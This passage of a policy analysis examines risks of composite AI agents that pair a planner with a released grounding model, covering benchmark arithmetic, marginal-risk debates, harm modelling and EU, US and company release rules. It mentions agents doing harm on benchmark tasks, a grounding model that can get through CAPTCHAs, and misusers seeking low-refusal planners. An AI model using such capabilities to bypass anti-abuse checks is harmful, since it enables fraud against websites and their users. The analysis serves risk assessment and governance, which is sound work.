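That limit no longer applies now that GPT-4V has been retired. A simple model shows the effect of a better planner. Suppose a planner has a correct plan for a share q of the tasks, every task needs ten clicks, and each click hits its target with probability a. If one miss ruins the task, the agent completes q × a¹⁰ of the tasks.

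| Share of tasks with a correct plan (q) | Completed at 90% accuracy per click | Completed at 95% | Completed with perfect clicking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10.5% | 18.0% | 30.0% |
| 80% | 27.9% | 47.9% | 80.0% |

Raising grounding accuracy from 90% to 95% adds 7.5 points to the agent's success rate with the weaker planner and 20 with the stronger one. For an agent with 90% grounding accuracy, the most that better grounding could add is 19.5 points with the weaker planner and 52.1 with the stronger one. A stronger planner therefore makes the same grounding model more valuable and potentially more dangerous.

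Real agents retry missed clicks, so the true effects are smaller. The published results can't confirm the pattern either. If the pattern held, GTA1-32B's lead over GTA1-7B would have grown in proportion to the scores, from 2.3 points with o3 to about 2.6 with GPT-5. Savarese and colleagues measured 2.4, and the 0.2-point difference is far too small for their tests to detect.

Better planners often click better too, which leaves less for a grounding model to add. If the stronger planner in the table hit 99% of its targets without help, it would complete 72.4% of the tasks alone. Perfect clicking could then add only 7.6 points, and a grounding model with 95% accuracy would make the agent worse. Planners seem to be approaching this point on OSWorld-Verified, where Claude Fable 5 completes 86.0% of the tasks alone, so no grounding model could add more than 14 points.

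A low limit on what a grounding model can add may only mean that the benchmark has become too easy. Claude Fable 5.1 completes 41.7% of OSWorld 2.0 tasks on the strict score, and no published result shows how many of the remaining 58.3 points depend on clicking. A limit for Fable 5 also does not cover other planners. Someone whose account Anthropic has closed, or who wants a planner that refuses less, may use one that clicks badly and gains far more from a grounding model.

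The assumption behind the limit can also fail. A planner sometimes describes the wrong button, and a grounding model that ignores part of the description may click the right one by chance, while a model that follows the description exactly would not. This is probably rare. A larger problem is that developers write a planner's instructions to suit the grounding model they have. Savarese and colleagues tell o3 and GPT-5 to prefer keyboard shortcuts to clicks. If testers kept those instructions and supplied perfect clicks, the planner would seldom click, and the test would understate what better grounding could add.

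The developer of a grounding model can run this test only with planners that exist before the model's release. The developer of a later planner is in the best position to run it for that planner, because they have the new planner before anyone else, can download every released grounding model, and can still delay or restrict access if the result is bad. A program can supply the perfect clicks where a page's code gives the exact position of each element, and a person can supply them elsewhere, as in SeeAct.

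If nobody supplies perfect clicks, the next best test is to attach the strongest released grounding models to the planner one at a time. Running five of them once each on OSWorld would cost about $1,300 in model fees at Agent S3's cost per task. The result would hold only until someone released a better grounding model.

When the new planner's weights are also public, its developer has one chance to test it with the grounding model, before release. After that, only outside researchers or public bodies can keep testing new pairs of planners and grounding models. They can warn people but can't withdraw either model.

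### Marginal risk and its critics

So far, the marginal gain has been a difference between two benchmark scores. Marginal risk is the corresponding idea for harm, and Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, made it central to the debate about released weights. They ask how much a released model adds to the risk of deliberate misuse beyond what closed models and older technology already allow. Their assessment has six steps. Applied to a grounding model and the threat of fake accounts, it might run as follows:

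1. Name the threat and the people behind it. A small group wants to register fake accounts on a website in bulk.
2. Describe the risk without the model. The group can already write scripts or pay people to fill in the forms.
3. Describe the existing defences. The website uses CAPTCHAs, phone checks and limits on sign-ups.
4. Look for evidence that the model adds to the risk. It might cope with pages that defeat a script, but so might a native agent that the group can already download.
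5. Ask how easily defenders could respond. The website can tighten its checks whichever model does the clicking.
6. State the assumptions. One is that CAPTCHAs still stop automated sign-ups, which is doubtful, since UI-TARS-1.5's own documentation mentions that it can get through them.

When Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps, they found six incomplete. In their own analysis of two cases, they judged the marginal risk of released models low for finding software vulnerabilities automatically, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the models too. They judged the marginal risk considerable for sexual images of real people made without consent, because released models had made such images much easier to produce and defences were weak.

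The framework's paper lists three limits. The framework does not weigh risks against benefits, can't cover threats that nobody has thought of, and does not make separate companies cooperate. The last limit matters for composite agents because the developers of the planner and the grounding model may have no contact with each other. The framework also addresses only deliberate misuse, so it leaves out misplaced clicks.

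The answer depends on the baseline, and Kapoor and colleagues also allow a comparison with a version hosted on the developer's own servers. A company hosting a grounding model could rarely tell that a single request was harmful, but it might notice an account that sends thousands of sign-up pages. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that, for hosted models in general, misuse is far easier to spot in an account's whole history than in individual requests. Compared with hosting, releasing a grounding model gives up a modest safeguard, much smaller than the one lost by releasing a planner.

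Critics object mainly to baselines that move with each release. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warns of a "boiling frog" scenario, in which each release adds a little risk and the total becomes unacceptable though no single release looks dangerous. For example, on the scores with o3, a rule allowing any release that adds less than three points would have passed both GTA1 models. It would also have passed ten successive models that each added 2.8 points, for the same 28-point total as Jedi-7B.

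*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) rejects judging an open release only by comparison with earlier open releases. Released weights cannot be withdrawn, so even a mistaken release becomes part of the baseline for the next one. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adds that organisations' figures for marginal risk are hard to compare because they use different baselines, including an earlier state of the world, their own previous model and competitors' models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found clauses in OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks that let them judge their safeguards partly by what rivals do.

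*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) supports using marginal risk for harms that existed before AI, such as cyberattacks, because total risk would include harm that AI did not cause. But the paper does not settle which baseline to measure marginal risk against, and it warns that each company could behave recklessly because it expects its competitors to.

A fixed baseline would stop the slow accumulation, but it can overstate what blocking a release would achieve. Measured against o3 alone, GTA1-7B adds 30.1 points and looks more dangerous than Jedi-7B. Yet blocking GTA1-7B would have prevented at most 2.1 of those points, since Jedi-7B was already public. A regulator should use the marginal figure to decide whether to block a particular release, but it also needs the total to decide how strong the defences must be, which a marginal limit alone would not take into account.

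Judging each release by its marginal effect also lets every developer disclaim responsibility for the same increase in capability. If Jedi-7B and GTA1-7B had appeared on the same day, each developer could have correctly said that withholding its own model would have changed almost nothing, yet o3's score would still have risen by about 30 points. To prevent this, both developers would have had to agree to withhold their models.

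### Why a task score is not a measure of harm

All the scores with o3 come from harmless tasks, such as changing a setting or filling in a spreadsheet. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) shows what else an estimate of harm needs. It breaks a threat into a scenario with several steps, estimates each step first without AI from historical rates, past incidents and expert judgement, and then estimates how AI changes it. For a composite agent, a simplified version would be:

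expected harm = attempts × share the planner accepts × share completed × share that gets past defences × harm per success

A benchmark score gives information about only one of these five factors, the share completed. Suppose one planner accepts 77% of harmful requests and completes 50% of those it accepts, while a second accepts 40% and completes 65%. Out of 1,000 harmful requests, the first completes 385 and the second 260. The second planner is more capable, but it completes about a third fewer harmful requests because it refuses more. The acceptance rates are close to those of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-5 on CUAHarm's computer tasks, and the completion rates are invented.

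Changing the grounding model barely changes the acceptance rate, because the planner decides whether to go ahead. If a new grounding model raised completion by 2.1 points, it would add about 16 harmful completions per 1,000 attempts with the first planner and about eight with the second. This estimate also assumes that a gain on ordinary tasks carries over to harmful ones, which nobody has shown for grounding models.

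The number of attempts can change too, because it depends on cost. At 72 cents per attempt, one success costs about $3.13 if an agent completes 23.0% of its tasks, $1.41 at 51.0% and $1.30 at 55.4%. The first grounding model cuts the cost of a success by more than half, and the later ones take off another 11 cents. That cost may matter more than the success rate for bulk fraud, where an attacker can retry, but it hardly matters for a single serious attack. Harm per success varies even more. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* illustrates this by noting that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

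*CENTRY* (2026) defines AI risk as the expected harm from a system's behaviour over a set period. It divides this risk among components such as the data, the hardware and the models, giving each a budget that its contribution must not exceed. This would work well if the contributions added up, but in a composite agent they multiply, so a grounding model that stayed within its budget with one planner could exceed it with another.

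Other researchers score the whole agent. *Boiling the Frog* (2026) gives an agent a series of harmless-looking requests to read and write files, and a judge then checks whether the files have ended up in an unsafe state. Scoring the model and its scaffold together in this way would suit composite agents. But the benchmark's agents work through file commands, so it can't show what a grounding model adds.

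OS-BLIND includes composite agents, and its results show that task-completion scores predict harm poorly. Working alone, UI-TARS-1.5-7B completes fewer than half as many OSWorld-Verified tasks as Claude 4.5 Sonnet, yet it did harm on more OS-BLIND tasks.

Ding and colleagues' tests also allow the marginal calculation to be made for harm instead of success. CoAct-1 did no more harm with UI-TARS-1.5-7B clicking than with Claude clicking, whichever model planned, so the released model added no harm by this measure. But the user requests in OS-BLIND are all innocent, so these results are weak evidence about people who set out to cause harm.

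## What do laws and developers' policies require before a grounding model is released?

None of the main AI rules in the European Union, California or New York requires developers of small grounding models to test them with a planner before release. Most of these rules depend on how much computation was used in training, and a 7-billion-parameter grounding model needs little. The rules require more of developers of the largest models, which include many of the planners.

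Jedi-7B is a good test case for these requirements. Xie and colleagues at the University of Hong Kong and Salesforce made it by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which Alibaba had released.

### Is it a general-purpose model?

The EU's AI Act sets separate duties for AI models and for AI systems, which are the finished products people build from models. The duties for models apply only to "general-purpose" models, which must have "significant generality" and perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently.

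Since that definition is hard to apply, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add an indicative test. A model probably counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

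A grounding model writes its coordinates as text, so it can generate language in a minimal sense. Whether Jedi-7B meets the compute threshold is less clear, because it inherited most of its abilities from Qwen2.5-VL. The Commission counts the compute used to train inherited weights when it tests for the most serious category of risk. If it does the same here, Jedi-7B exceeds the threshold.

A model can pass the compute test without being general-purpose. The Commission gives the example of a model that generates text and took 10²⁴ operations to train, ten times the threshold, but can only transcribe speech. It is not general-purpose because its set of tasks is too narrow. A model that only turns descriptions into points looks much like the transcription model.

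But the exception depends on what the model can do, not on what its developer built it for. Jedi-7B also learned to describe interface elements, and it may have kept some of Qwen2.5-VL's general abilities after fine-tuning. UI-TARS-1.5-7B also works as a native agent, so it would be hard to call it narrow. A developer that wants to rely on the exception should test what else its model can do.

### Who is the provider of a fine-tuned model?

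Even if Jedi-7B is general-purpose, its developers have duties only if they count as its "provider". Someone who modifies another company's model becomes the provider of the result if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third as much compute as training the original model.

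The guidelines include a formula for estimating compute from hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H the peak speed of each chip and U the share of that speed actually achieved. Fine-tuning Jedi-7B took about 30 hours (108,000 seconds) on 64 H100 chips, and the Commission gives the H100's peak speed as 989 trillion operations per second. That is 6.8 × 10²¹ operations at full speed, or 3.4 × 10²¹ at the 50% utilisation the Commission assumes in its own examples. GTA1-7B's final training, on 16 chips for two days, used at most 2.7 × 10²¹ operations.

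The comparison also requires an estimate of the compute used to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The guidelines approximate a large language model's training compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. The language models in the Commission's worked examples trained on between 3.3 trillion and 36 trillion tokens. With that many tokens, a model with 7 billion parameters would have needed between 1.4 × 10²³ and 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations.

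| EU test | Threshold (operations) | Compute that counts for Jedi-7B | Over the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose model | 10²³ | 1.4 × 10²³ to 1.5 × 10²⁴, including the base model | Yes |
| Modifier becomes provider | 4.6 × 10²² to 5.0 × 10²³ (a third of the base model) | At most 6.8 × 10²¹ | No |
| Modifier becomes provider, base compute unknown | 3.3 × 10²² | At most 6.8 × 10²¹ | No |
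| Presumed systemic risk | 10²⁵ | 1.4 × 10²³ to 1.5 × 10²⁴, including the base model | No |

The third row applies only when a modifier can neither find out nor estimate the base model's compute. Jedi-7B's fine-tuning used at most about a fifth of the figure in that row, so the 30% error the Commission allows in such estimates would not change the answer.

The estimate leaves out a lot of data preparation. Xie and colleagues had GPT-4o and Claude write annotations, and ran UI-TARS-72B over older datasets to remove bad examples. For models without systemic risk, only compute that directly updates the model's weights counts, so this preparation is excluded.

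Alibaba therefore remains the provider of the underlying model, and the people who fine-tuned it into a grounding model have no duties under these rules. If Alibaba had done the fine-tuning itself, its duties would have covered the result regardless of the compute used, because the result would have been part of its own model's lifecycle.

The one-third rule measures training compute, and a grounding model can improve a lot with little of it. Jedi-7B, for example, became much better at locating elements after 30 hours of fine-tuning. A regulator could call this a significant change in capabilities, which is the underlying test, and the European Commission allows case-by-case assessment. But the Commission's *General FAQ* says modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they pass the one-third threshold. A small developer that reads the FAQ will reasonably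 conclude that it is exempt.

GTA1-7B descends from UI-TARS-1.5-7B, which descends from a Qwen model. If each developer in such a chain compares only its own step with the model it started from, every step can stay under a third while the total goes well over. Seven fine-tunings the size of Jedi's would together exceed a third of the lowest estimate for the base model, yet apparently none of the seven developers would become a provider.

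### What a provider would have to do

If a grounding model's developer did pass the one-third threshold, its duties would cover only the modification. It would have to document the changes, adopt a copyright policy for the data it added and publish a summary of those data. If it released the model under a free and open-source licence, it would no longer have to write technical documentation for authorities or for companies building on the model.

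The remaining requirements are about copyright and a data summary. Neither requires the developer to count wrong clicks, check whether the model declines when a target is missing, or connect the model to a planner. To qualify for the open-source exemption, the developer must publish the model's capabilities and limitations and the technical means of integrating it into a system. For a grounding model, that should include its coordinate scale and, ideally, its refusal rate. The Commission does not require a particular test.

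The Act requires safety testing only for general-purpose models "with systemic risk". It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses such risk, and the Commission can also designate a smaller model whose capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced ones. Grounding models seem to fit these criteria poorly, because a model too narrow to be general-purpose can't be designated, and a grounding model's impact comes mostly from the planner.

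### What the Code of Practice asks of planner developers

Developers of systemic-risk models can show that they comply with the Act by following a voluntary code. The relevant part is the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which independent experts drafted. Its chairs expected it to apply to between 5 and 15 companies and gave o3 as an example of a model it covers, so it includes the planners in many 2025 agents.

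The chapter applies to models, not systems, but its signatories agree to consider, as far as they can reasonably foresee, the other software into which people may build their models. An appendix on testing requires signatories to draw out a model's full abilities, for instance by changing its scaffolding and tools or by fine-tuning it. They must do this at least as well as the misusers they are worried about could, and under conditions that match how they expect people to use the model.

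Those expected conditions include integrations that people already use with similar models, if the signatory knows of them and can't rule out the same use of its own model. This covers other developers' components. Jedi, GTA1 and Agent S2.5 publicly paired o3 with a grounding model that OpenAI did not make. A signatory releasing a successor to o3 could hardly claim to be unaware of these pairings, so on a plain reading it should test the new planner with a strong released grounding model wherever clicking affects the risk. The chapter also lists computer use, access to other AI models and interactions with them as possible sources of risk.

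Signatories must also leave a safety margin for capabilities that improve after the assessment, though the chapter gives no method for setting its size. They must report the foreseeable conditions under which their reasons for going ahead would no longer hold, and the release of a much better grounding model could be one such condition. The examples of monitoring after release include watching software repositories for patterns of use, which would reveal a toolkit that joins any planner to any grounding model.

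The code's reach is still limited. It concentrates on four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must look for other risks, but bulk fake accounts or an accidentally deleted folder would rarely be serious enough to count. A planner below the systemic-risk threshold falls outside the code, even if it seldom refuses anything. The planner's developer may have to test it with the grounding model, but the grounding model's developer has no matching duty.

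Outsiders can't easily tell how thoroughly companies do this. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared what eight developers had reported with the code's appendix. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it lists flexible token limits in cybersecurity tests and results over five attempts in weapons tests. Both methods vary the tokens or attempts given to the model itself, which is a different kind of test from attaching another company's model.

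Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and to demand that they recall a model. A recall would work for a hosted planner but not for copies of a grounding model that users have already downloaded.

### Who answers for the combined system?

A company that builds a composite agent and sells it in the EU may count as its provider, and then has to meet the Act's requirements for systems. A business that assembles an agent for its own use can also count as a provider. The most demanding requirements apply only to uses the Act lists as high-risk, so an agent for general office work may face few requirements.

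A private user can download GTA1-7B, pay for access to a commercial planner and run both in a free scaffold. No company has put that combination on the market. No EU rule makes anyone responsible for the combined system beyond whatever the planner's developer tested under the code, and the user has no duty to assess it.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the European Union's AI Act, gives the European Commission's AI Office exclusive charge of a system when the same company or group developed both the system and the general-purpose model inside it. There are exceptions, including for critical infrastructure, banks and law enforcement. An agent that a company builds entirely from its own models therefore has one supervisor. If a start-up builds an agent from other companies' models, national authorities supervise the agent and the Commission supervises the models. The clause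 refers to "the model" in the singular, so it is unclear whether the AI Office would have exclusive charge if a planner's developer added a downloaded grounding model to its own product.

The amendment gave companies more time to prepare for the high-risk rules, but it did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models, as the law firm Steptoe points out in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*. Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025, such as the Qwen model behind Jedi-7B, have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

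### California, New York and NIST

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to "frontier" models, which took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, including fine-tuning and other later modifications. Even on the highest estimate for its base model, Jedi-7B used less than a sixtieth of that threshold. Most of the law's duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

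New York's RAISE Act has the same compute threshold, and amendments agreed when Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 brought it close to California's SB 53. Both laws could cover the planner in a composite agent, but neither has a category for an agent whose parts come from different developers. SB 53 lets each company decide which outside tools to include in its tests.

NIST AI 800-1 is voluntary guidance from the US standards institute on managing the misuse of "dual-use foundation models". Its second public draft, from January 2025, gives more weight to marginal risk and to the different roles of companies along the supply chain, both of which matter for a composite agent. But the term "dual-use foundation model" comes from a 2023 executive order, since revoked, that limited it to models with at least tens of billions of parameters, so a 7-billion-parameter model is too small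 to qualify.

### Company frameworks and the gpt-oss tests

The large developers' own policies address scaffolds more fully than the American laws do. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for testing with the best scaffolds then available and with a version of the model that rarely refuses. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, six months' worth of accumulated fine-tuning and other enhancements was a reason to reassess a model. Both policies govern the companies' own frontier models, so they could lead a company to test its planner with someone else's grounding model, but they require nothing of whoever releases the grounding model.

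OpenAI's work on gpt-oss, a pair of language models whose weights it published in August 2025, is the closest precedent for testing what others might do with a released model. Before the release, OpenAI's researchers fine-tuned the larger model to be as capable as they could make it in biology, using a web browser, and in cybersecurity, using hacking exercises in a coding environment. The resulting models did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" risk level. Compared with other released models, gpt-oss raised biological capability slightly at most.

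The gpt-oss test addresses two of the problems with releasing weights, because it assumes that users will remove the refusals and it measures the model with tools attached. For a grounding model, the tool that matters is the planner, so an equivalent test would attach planners that rarely refuse and let the testers fine-tune the grounding model for the target software. The fixed comparison with o3 would work less well, because a grounding model's results will improve when a better planner is released, whereas gpt-oss's results depended mainly on gpt-oss itself.

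### What licences add

Many grounding models carry permissive licences. UI-TARS-1.5-7B and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL both use Apache 2.0, which allows almost any use, including commercial. The smallest Qwen2.5-VL, from which Xie and colleagues trained Jedi-3B, has a research licence that forbids commercial use. The licence for the largest requires companies with more than 100 million monthly users to make a separate agreement.

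These limits protect Alibaba's business more than the public. They also disqualify it from the EU's documentation exemption for free and open-source models, because the Commission does not accept a licence as free and open-source if it restricts the model to research or adds conditions above a certain number of users. The Commission does accept narrow safety terms, such as a ban on uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, if they are proportionate and don't discriminate. A grounding model's developer could therefore forbid fraud without losing the exemption.

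Such a term would probably deter a company that the developer could sue, but not someone registering fake accounts from a home computer.

A licence can, however, change who is legally responsible. If a developer first supplies its general-purpose model outside the EU and clearly excludes use there, a company that builds the model into an agent and sells it in the EU becomes the provider of both the model and the agent. The duties then fall on that company, which is the only one in the chain that chose both the planner and the grounding model.
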